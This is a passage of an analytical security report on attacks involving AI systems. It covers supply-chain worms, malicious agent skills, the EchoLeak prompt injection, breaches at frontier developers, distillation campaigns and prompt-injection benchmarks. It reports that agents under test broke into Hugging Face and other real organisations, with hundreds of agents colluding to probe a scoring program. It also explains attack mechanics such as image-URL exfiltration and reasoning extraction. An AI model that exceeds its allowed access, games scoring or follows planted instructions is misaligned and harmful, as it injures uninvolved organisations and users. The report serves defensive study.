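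Mini Shai-Hulud also used coding assistants to stay on infected machines. Like the North Korean group that attacked cryptocurrency platforms, it added a command to the settings file that Claude Code reads when it starts. If a programmer removed the infected package but overlooked the settings file, the malware could run again the next time Claude Code started. This technique doesn't depend on AI, and the worm also used it with VS Code, an ordinary code editor. Still, security teams that check malware's usual hiding places may not yet check an assistant's settings.

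A second wave, called Miasma, followed in June. SC Media (2026), summarising an OWASP round-up, reports that this wave put backdoors into 32 of Red Hat's packages for cloud services and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories. The two waves abused settings files for Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor.

These figures count packages and repositories, and the number of organisations that ran the malware is unknown. SC Media also reports that the packages in the May wave represent more than 518 million downloads. That figure measures the packages' popularity, and most of the downloads would have been of clean versions. The known victims include OpenAI, where the worm reached two employees' devices. Neither wave has a separate public estimate of losses.

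### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, often with wide access to their files and accounts. Users extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code for new tasks. Anyone can publish a skill on its marketplace, ClawHub.

In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, reported that some of these packages were malicious. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes packages that looked like ordinary skills but contained hidden code to run commands on the user's computer. The attackers used the skills to get in and were probably after whatever the computer contained. A user who installed a skill to manage a calendar, for example, might have let a stranger copy private files or install more malware.

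Google doesn't report the number of victims or estimate losses, and it describes the method as opportunistic. It also warns that legitimate but poorly written skills can leave passwords where a malicious skill or a planted instruction could reach them. OpenClaw has since arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill on ClawHub. The scan checks what the code does and whether the skill contains unsafe instructions, then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it.

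These attacks depend only partly on AI. Hidden code in a skill works much like hidden code in a browser extension, and criminals have distributed malicious extensions for years. But people give agents unusually broad access so that the agents can act for them, which makes a malicious add-on more useful to an attacker. A skill could also cause harm without any malicious code, through plain-language instructions to the agent, and browser extensions have no close equivalent to this.

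### The tokens behind a sales chatbot

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let companies connect it to other business software, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. To allow the connection, a company's Salesforce system gave Drift an access token. Anyone who had the token could read the same records as Drift without a password.

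Mandiant, which investigated the theft for Salesloft, found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. Google's investigators reported that the attacker used the tokens between about 8 and 18 August to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce. They knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

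The attacker apparently wanted credentials as well as customer lists. Google's investigators saw that the attacker had searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys, which customers sometimes include when they ask a company's support staff for help. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the data taken from its Salesforce system and replaced them all. There is no reliable public total for the losses.

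AI was incidental to the attack. The attacker didn't need to trick the chatbot or even message it, and a survey tool with the same access to Salesforce would have been just as useful. The case still matters for AI security because companies now give many assistants similar access tokens, often for mail and documents as well as customer records.

### An email that could instruct Copilot

EchoLeak is different because it depended on how a language model reads text. The security company Aim Security described the attack in June 2025. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and documents to answer questions.

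An attacker would send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot might retrieve the email along with confidential documents. The model could then follow the hidden instructions and put confidential information into the address of an image. When the employee's program tried to load the image, it would send that information to the attacker. Microsoft had defences against several of these steps, but the researchers found ways around them.

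Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak was a demonstration, with no known victims or losses. Unlike outsiders, Microsoft could search its records for attacks, but it also had an interest in finding none. Researchers were behind EchoLeak, as they were behind nearly all the prompt injections in PointGuard AI's tracker.

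AI was essential to EchoLeak. An ordinary search program would have found and displayed the malicious email but wouldn't have followed the instructions in it. Besides the model's mistake, the attack required the application to give the model a stranger's email together with confidential documents, and to let the model's answer trigger an outside connection.

### Whether these are ordinary software attacks

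In most of these cases, the attackers got in largely as they would in an ordinary software attack. Help Net Security names eight projects or companies that TeamPCP allegedly attacked, and only LiteLLM and Mistral AI are mainly concerned with AI. The group reached LiteLLM through Trivy, so it may have attacked LiteLLM only because it got the publishing keys that way. The theft from Drift and the October attack on LiteLLM also began with ordinary access to code and credentials.

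This weakens the claim that attackers have turned to AI software in particular. TeamPCP attacks software that many people install, and AI libraries are now widely installed. Excluding every case in which AI was incidental to the break-in would leave only EchoLeak, which was never a real attack, and perhaps some of the OpenClaw skills. But excluding those cases would not make frontier systems a more common entry point, because the attackers got in through scanners, packages, skills and integrations, whether or not these count as AI software.

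The objection is less convincing as an account of what attackers want. The October attacker looked first for tokens to AI models and tested whether stolen cloud accounts had access to such models. Ten years ago, an attacker might have used the same accounts to mine cryptocurrency. Criminals now have another reason to rob companies that have no frontier model of their own, because those companies may have paid access to one.

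Most of the controls that would have helped are also ordinary. In both attacks on LiteLLM, the malicious versions were available for only a few hours, so customers who waited a day before installing a new version would have avoided them. However, waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it only works if somebody else discovers the malware in the meantime. The controls in the table would probably have stopped the attack or prevented most of the harm, although a determined attacker might have found another way in.

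| Case | Entry point | Objective | Role of AI | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeamPCP and LiteLLM, March 2026 | Poisoned security scanner, then a poisoned library | Cloud and AI keys to sell | Incidental to entry; AI keys added to the value | Fixed software versions; publishing keys kept away from the scanner |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Leaked key that the company had not cancelled | Cloud credentials and paid access to models | Incidental to entry; central to one objective | Cancelling the leaked key; limiting what the GitHub token could do |
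| Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, May and June 2026 | Infected packages | Developers' credentials | Incidental; assistants offered another hiding place | Waiting before installing new versions; checking assistants' settings files |
| OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | Malicious add-ons | Probably data and access on users' computers | Partly essential, because of the agent's broad access | Scanning skills before publication; restricting the agent's access |
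| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Salesloft's code account, then stolen customer tokens | Customer records and the credentials in them | Incidental | Better protection of stored tokens; narrower access to Salesforce |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 (demonstration) | Email with hidden instructions | Confidential documents and emails | Essential | Keeping strangers' text apart from confidential data; blocking outside connections |

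## Case reports: incidents at frontier developers

Few incidents at frontier developers are public. Five are documented well enough to compare. Three affected OpenAI, one affected Anthropic and one affected Google. The attackers took designs for AI supercomputers, staff discussions, customer details and credentials, and they gained access to a restricted model. There is no public evidence that anyone copied a model's weights in any of the five incidents.

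### Three incidents at OpenAI

The New York Times' *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024) describes the earliest and least detailed case. It reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they thought the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The newspaper published its report in July 2024.

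Staff discussions can be valuable even if they contain no code or weights. A competitor that learned OpenAI had tried and abandoned a training method could avoid an expensive experiment. It isn't publicly known how the hacker got in or whether the hacker wanted this kind of information.

The second case began at a supplier, Mixpanel, which measures how people use websites. OpenAI used it on the site where programmers manage their access to OpenAI's models. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that hackers got into Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message and that Mixpanel detected the incident on 8 November 2025. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the attacker exported names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no chats, passwords or API keys.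 Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the incident the next day. OpenAI also stopped using Mixpanel.

The attacker may not have been targeting OpenAI in particular, since Mixpanel has other customers. OpenAI warned that the data could be used for phishing. Someone who knows a programmer's name, email address and account number can write a convincing message about a problem with the account. If the programmer then gives away a key, the theft at Mixpanel will have led to a theft from an OpenAI customer.

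In the third case, the worm Mini Shai-Hulud reached two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026 through an infected TanStack package. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal code repositories that the two could use. The attackers copied a limited number of credentials. The repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Computers check these signatures to confirm that an app comes from OpenAI, so someone with a stolen certificate might make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI found no misuse but replaced the certificates, and Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June.

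A simple delay before installing newly released packages would have prevented this. OpenAI had begun to configure its computers to wait after an earlier incident involving a code library called Axios, but the two devices didn't have the new settings yet. OpenAI published its account on 13 May, two days after the largest wave of the worm, and wrote that it had found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, though it hired an outside forensics firm.

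### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum got access the same day. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training startup.

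The theft at Mercor therefore helped people reach a model that Mercor may never have used. Stolen background knowledge, such as how a company names its internal addresses, rarely looks serious, but it can make a contractor's ordinary access much more useful.

The group apparently wanted to try the model. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the group had used it regularly but not for cybersecurity. The Next Web reports that Anthropic saw no evidence that the group had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. Anthropic has since revoked the access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC.

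According to Fortune, the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks after the launch. Anthropic had probably not noticed, or it would presumably have cut them off. The group did no known damage, but a foreign intelligence service with the same access could have spent those two weeks looking for flaws in other countries' software, and would have been less likely to reveal its access by giving a journalist a live demonstration.

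### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the data centres that train its AI models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded the material to his own computer. The US Department of Justice first charged him with stealing more than 500 files, and a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000.

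The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would help someone build infrastructure for training models, but the published descriptions don't mention model weights. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding founded a company in China in 2023. In one document, the company claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-processor platform and proposed to copy and improve it. Prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was in China, he had an intern scan his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

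A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. The restitution was nearly $190,000 (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

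The court has upheld the claim that an employee stole trade secrets and tried to build a business on them, which is narrower than the common description of the case as Chinese espionage. The restitution is a poor estimate of Google's loss, which depends on whether anyone ever uses the designs.

### Whether attackers usually come through suppliers and staff

| Case | Entry point | Probable objective | What the attacker obtained | Delay before the public knew |
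|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messaging system, early 2023 | Not public | Unclear | Details of technology from staff discussions | More than a year |
| OpenAI data at Mixpanel, November 2025 | Phishing message to a supplier | Customer data | Names, email addresses and account details | About two and a half weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's access | Use of the model | Use of the model for at least two weeks | Two weeks, through journalists |
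| OpenAI employees' devices, May 2026 | Infected software package | Credentials | Some credentials from code repositories | About two days |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | An employee's own access | Designs for AI supercomputers | More than 1,000 files, according to the indictment | Nearly 22 months from the first upload to the indictment |

In four of the five cases, the attacker got in through a supplier, a member of staff or an ordinary software package. The entry point in the fifth isn't public. If only half of all incidents at frontier developers began in one of these ways, the chance that all four cases with a known entry point did would be about 6 percent. That calculation assumes a random sample, which these cases are not.

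How an attacker gets access affects whether the public hears of an incident. When a supplier loses data, at least one other company knows and has its own customers to inform. A worm such as Mini Shai-Hulud hits many companies at once, so researchers and journalists are already looking for victims. An insider incident may become public through a court case. If an intruder broke directly into a training cluster, perhaps only the developer would know. Suppliers, worms and insiders could therefore account for most public cases even if direct break-ins were fairly common.

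Suppliers, staff and ordinary software account for most of the ways into any company, so a bank's list of incidents would probably look much the same. The pattern shows that frontier developers have the same weaknesses as other firms, but it reveals little about how well they guard their models' weights. How far the attackers got is more informative. Ding had legitimate access to information about the training infrastructure. In the other four cases, there is no public evidence that an outsider reached the machines on which a developer trains its models.

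The cases also show that an attack on a frontier developer isn't necessarily an attack on a frontier system. Mixpanel's data and the two employees' devices lie outside the infrastructure for training and serving models. If only that infrastructure and the models themselves count as frontier systems, the group that used Mythos is the clearest case of outsiders targeting one, and they wanted to use it rather than copy it.

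### How a distillation attack works

In a distillation attack, the attacker uses the developer's own interface as a customer, so they don't need to go through a supplier or employee. Distillation is a normal training method. Developers often train a smaller, cheaper "student" model on a large "teacher" model's answers to many questions. Distillation becomes an attack when a competitor uses somebody else's model as the teacher, against the provider's terms.

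Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories buy it from resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that spread requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace any account that gets banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It mixed in requests from unrelated customers, which made the laboratories' requests harder to detect.

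A laboratory that wants to improve its model's data analysis might then write one instruction addressed to an expert analyst and send tens of thousands of variations, each with a different problem. Each one looks like an ordinary customer's request. The developer can recognise the campaign only by comparing many accounts and finding that their requests all target the same narrow skill.

The attackers particularly want the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. A student model trained only on the final answer to a difficult problem learns little about how to solve the next one, while the intermediate steps give it much more to imitate. Developers therefore often show customers a summary and hide the full reasoning.

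Attackers have tried several ways around this. In the campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, they told the model to write its reasoning in the user's language. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks they wanted to copy Gemini's abilities in languages other than English. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to look at a finished answer and write out the reasoning that might have led to it. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning the model actually used, but it can still be good training material.

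The laboratory then trains its own model, the student. In the simplest method, the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer to each question more probable, one piece of text at a time. After enough examples, the student also tends to answer new questions the way the teacher would. In another method, the student writes several answers, the teacher grades them, and training makes answers like the highly graded ones more probable. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading as well.

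Two laboratories apparently used their own customers' requests as a free source of realistic questions for Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded about 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and showed the customers Claude's answers. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with people who used its models through other companies' tools. If this is correct, the customers were wronged as well as Anthropic, because a Kimi customer who pasted in a confidential contract would have unknowingly sent it to an American company.

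### The scale of the campaigns

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which counts exchanges (a request and its answer). It published one set in February 2026 and another in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The September figures below are given as Infobae reports them.

| Laboratory | Reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | More than 151 million (May to July) |
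| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | – | More than 3.4 million (June and July) |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Named, no figure given |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. Some of the growth could reflect better detection, since Anthropic can count only the campaigns it finds. But for better detection alone to explain an elevenfold difference, Anthropic would have had to miss a great deal of traffic in its February count. DeepSeek's total over two weeks in July was also about 80 times what Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

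Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a republished Reuters story, reports that Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A programmer whose coding agent runs all day might also send hundreds of requests, so per-account limits would probably either miss much of the campaign or inconvenience legitimate customers.

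Alibaba's alleged distillation campaign was about 1,500 times the size of the largest case Google has published, which targeted Gemini. But Google's cases came from more varied sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes researchers and private companies from all over the world, so distillation isn't only a dispute between American and Chinese firms.

Nobody outside the developers can easily check these figures. Anthropic links accounts to laboratories through IP addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, and it says other companies saw some of the same activity. It also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. That gives it a reason to publicise large campaigns, though not necessarily to invent them.

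American government agencies support the general accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, five of which Anthropic also named. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and believe the Chinese government probably knows about it. The agencies may have relied partly on information from Anthropic and its competitors, which would make their support less independent.

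Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. These include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, months after R1 came out. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of this, but the dates don't fit as written.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* describes this measure as the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extract. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

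Such a reduction would be impressive, but the remaining 1 to 10 percent would not include campaigns that Anthropic fails to detect. The range is also wide. A 99 percent cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 1.5 million, while a 90 percent cut would leave 15 million, nearly as many as in the three campaigns that alarmed Anthropic in February.

Some distillation is beyond developers' control. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies also buy records of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts. The buyer never contacts the developer's systems, so the developer has no suspicious traffic to block.

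### Security incident or breach of terms

People disagree about whether distillation belongs in a count of security incidents. Computer security traditionally protects the confidentiality of data, its integrity (nobody has altered it) and the availability of a service. Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that distillation attacks don't threaten any of these for an AI service, and calls them intellectual property theft and a violation of Google's terms. On this view, a distiller resembles a publisher who buys a competitor's encyclopaedia and copies the articles. The competitor may have a good legal case even though there was no break-in.

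The NSA, CISA and FBI published their warning as a cybersecurity advisory and describe the activity as malicious. They also refer repeatedly to violated terms of use, so they evidently consider the two descriptions compatible. They recommend measures that companies use against intruders, such as looking for abnormal accounts and sharing intelligence. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the copied material is less useful.

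Tom's Hardware reports that China rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. The article also raises the objection that American developers trained their own models on pirated books and text copied from websites. If training on other people's work without permission is theft, American developers have done it too. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a laboratory that opens thousands of accounts under false names has attacked anyone.

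Whether distillation is best counted as an incident against a frontier system depends on what the distiller did. If a laboratory pays for ordinary answers through an account that breaks the rules, no system has been compromised in the usual sense, and the event is better classed as fraud or breach of contract. If it uses stolen keys, there is an incident, but the victim is the keys' owner. If it gets around a technical protection to obtain reasoning that the developer deliberately hides, it has taken confidential data from a frontier system. Infobae reports that Moonshot did this using a method called cross-session replay. Google's view that confidentiality is not at risk is hard to apply to that case.

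How distillation campaigns are counted has a large effect on the frontier share. Of the 14 attacks in PointGuard AI's tracker, two were aimed at a frontier model, and one of those was the distillation campaign against Gemini. Without it, the share is 1 in 13, or 8 percent. Keeping it and adding one entry for each of the seven laboratories that Anthropic named in September raises the share to 9 in 21, or 43 percent. That isn't a serious estimate, because it adds only frontier cases and leaves out everything else the tracker missed. But people could honestly disagree about whether frontier systems were a rare target that year or one of the main ones.

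### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights

Neither the five incidents nor the distillation campaigns involved a confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights. However, weights that developers had already shared with outsiders have leaked. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older Mistral model.

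The lack of a confirmed theft is strong evidence that none has happened only if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose an analyst, before looking at any reports, puts the chance that somebody has stolen a frontier developer's model weights at 20 percent. If nine out of ten thefts would be public by now, the absence of reports should lower her estimate to about 2 percent. If half would be public, it should fall to 11 percent, and if only one in ten would be, to 18 percent.

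The chance that a theft of model weights becomes public probably depends on the thief. A criminal who wants money has to threaten the developer or find buyers, and either can attract attention. An activist would publish the weights, and other people would soon recognise the model by its answers. An intelligence service could secretly run the copy on its own machines for years. The lack of public reports is therefore good evidence that nobody has put a leading closed model on the open internet, but weak evidence that no government has one.

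The five known incidents give little reason to expect quick disclosure. A newspaper revealed the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI more than a year after it happened. Ding uploaded files for about a year, and the group with access to Mythos was still using it when journalists reported the story. A theft of weights might be easier to notice, because weights are much larger than a set of documents and developers may watch them more closely, but the developer would still have to decide to announce it.

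The distillation campaigns provide some indirect evidence. A laboratory with Claude's weights could run the model itself and record as much of its reasoning as it liked, so it would have little reason to send Anthropic millions of requests through fraudulent accounts. The laboratories that Anthropic named therefore probably didn't have the weights of the models they were querying, though they could have had older ones. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which suggests that a stolen copy would quickly lose some of its appeal.

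Distillation may also make weight theft less attractive. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers once had to break into a company to steal its technology, but can now try to copy some of a model's abilities through legitimate access. However, the copy is usually incomplete, and better defences against distillation could make break-ins more attractive again.

### Break-ins by models under test

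In 2026 several frontier developers discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The frontier systems were the source of these attacks, and the targets were mostly ordinary software and services.

The best-documented case is a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which OpenAI said one of its models caused. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) highlights the danger of removing the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. A developer may remove them in a test to measure the model's full capabilities, which is hard to do if the model refuses to attack anything. Outsiders are then protected mainly by the isolation of the test environment.

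*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents during a test. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. No criminal had directed them, and they had no apparent interest in Hugging Face's money or customers.

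Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Axios reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, nonetheless praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three models entered the systems of real organisations because Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. The tests were supposed to involve practice targets, but the models could reach the internet. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, and a Meta model broke into an outside service, also during tests.

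The organisations harmed had no part in the tests and had not agreed to the risk. They could have reduced the harm as they would with any other intruder, by fixing flaws and protecting credentials. The developers could have prevented it by disconnecting the test machines from the internet and checking that they were isolated. These cases are therefore a reason to spend more on security at frontier developers, even though nobody was attacking them.

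The incidents also took a long time to become public. Anthropic disclosed its first three cases at the end of July, although the earliest dated from April, and Google took about four months to disclose its own. At least one of Anthropic's cases and Google's case happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but neither company had disclosed them when Delangue described that attack as "possibly the first of its kind".

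## Experiments: whether the weakness lies in the model or in the application

A prompt injection succeeds only if the planted text reaches the model, the model follows it, and the application allows the resulting action. An incident report describes a case in which all three happened, so it can't show whether a better model or a stricter application would have done more to prevent it. Comparing many incidents might show this, but real prompt injection attacks are rare in the records, and EchoLeak was only a demonstration.

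Researchers can separate the two causes by changing the model while keeping the application the same, then changing the application while keeping the model the same. Suppose a planted email reaches the insurer's model in 20 percent of attempts, the model follows the email's instructions in 10 percent of those cases, and the application allows half of the resulting actions. The attack then succeeds 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 percent of the time. A model that follows such instructions a tenth as often cuts this to 0.1 percent, and so does an application that blocks 95 percent of the actions instead of half. Which change is the better investment depends on how far each figure can be reduced and how much the reduction costs.

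Many experiments cover only part of this chain. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) tests the model alone and finds no link between a model's size and its security. The test can't estimate how often a poisoned document would reach the model through a particular company's search system.

### AgentDojo's two scores

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) introduced a test environment that researchers still use, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. It simulates four settings: an office with mail, calendar and files; a bank; a travel service; and a team chat (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). A user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while one of the emails contains a planted instruction to send calendar entries to an outside server. When the agent stops, a program checks the simulated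 accounts to see whether it sent the summary and whether it sent the calendar entries.

The agent gets one score for the work it completes and another for the attacks it obeys. Both scores are necessary because an agent that refused every request would never obey an attacker but would be useless. The designers also give the agent the malicious task directly, as if it came from the user. If the agent fails even then, it may have failed to carry out the planted version because it was unable to, rather than because it resisted the attack.

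The designers called their attacks and defences relatively simple, and models have improved since. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic writes that Claude models have saturated most public prompt-injection benchmarks. They score so well that the tests barely distinguish one model from the next. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a newer test, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't do well by ignoring every instruction in the material it reads.

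### Different models in the same scenarios

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with 22 models from eight developers and 44 simulated deployments. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. That is about 3.4 percent of attempts. The paper gives an overall rate of 12.7 percent because it divides successes by user sessions, which could each include several attempts.

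Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat. The comparison is rough because the two groups didn't cover identical goals. But it suggests that models are worse at resisting instructions hidden in a document than attacks typed by a user, and companies create this danger when they connect a model to mail and files.

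Zou and colleagues found that more capable models were generally only slightly harder to attack, with many exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally more resistant. Its o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different resistance. Anthropic's models were the most resistant. A company therefore can't assume that the most capable model is also the most secure.

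The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt produced a violation in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, depending on the model, and most models failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. Because these attacks had already succeeded, the rates show what a well-equipped attacker could achieve rather than a typical one. Attacks that beat the more resistant models also tended to work on the others, so a single planted text could threaten agents built on several developers' models.

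A later competition focused on instructions hidden in outside material. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A seventeenfold difference in the same competition is good evidence that the model matters a great deal. The paper also includes 95 published attacks that worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on none of the closed models, so attacks don't always transfer between models.

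### What the 2026 system cards report

Gray Swan turned attacks from that series of competitions into a benchmark, and the July card gives results for several developers' models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 percent against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The figure was 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Attackers succeeded more often against the other two versions, Terra (30.4 percent) and Luna (43.9 percent).

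OpenAI's own tests ranked its three models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for hidden instructions of 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna. The two companies used different tests, and a customer choosing between the three models could reach opposite conclusions depending on which company's results they read.

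The same model can score very differently when the test changes. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported results on a Gray Swan benchmark enlarged by nine scenarios. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 4.8 percent, more than twice the July figure. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, 1.0 percent, and the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had 9.2 percent.

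Results on the coding tests changed far more. In July, Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts against Opus 5. For the September card, Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93 percent. Anthropic considers this attacker to have a large advantage over a real one, because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Still, the low July figure was partly due to a weaker attacker.

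The September results also reflect a safety measure meant for another purpose. When a filter suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic's system has the older Opus 4.8 answer it instead of the newer model. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64 percent of Fable 5.1's requests. The attacker succeeded in 56.87 percent of attempts overall, but no attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

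Those 2,826 requests may have contained easier attacks, because the filter had removed the ones that looked most like hacking. But if the difference is real, the main weakness in this test was in the part of the frontier system that the developer uses to choose which model answers, rather than in the new model or the customer's application.

### Why a low rate per attempt still matters

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* was right to describe a 1 percent success rate in one of Anthropic's earlier browser tests as a meaningful risk. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent.

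In practice, risk often grows more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test, a very strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with 100.

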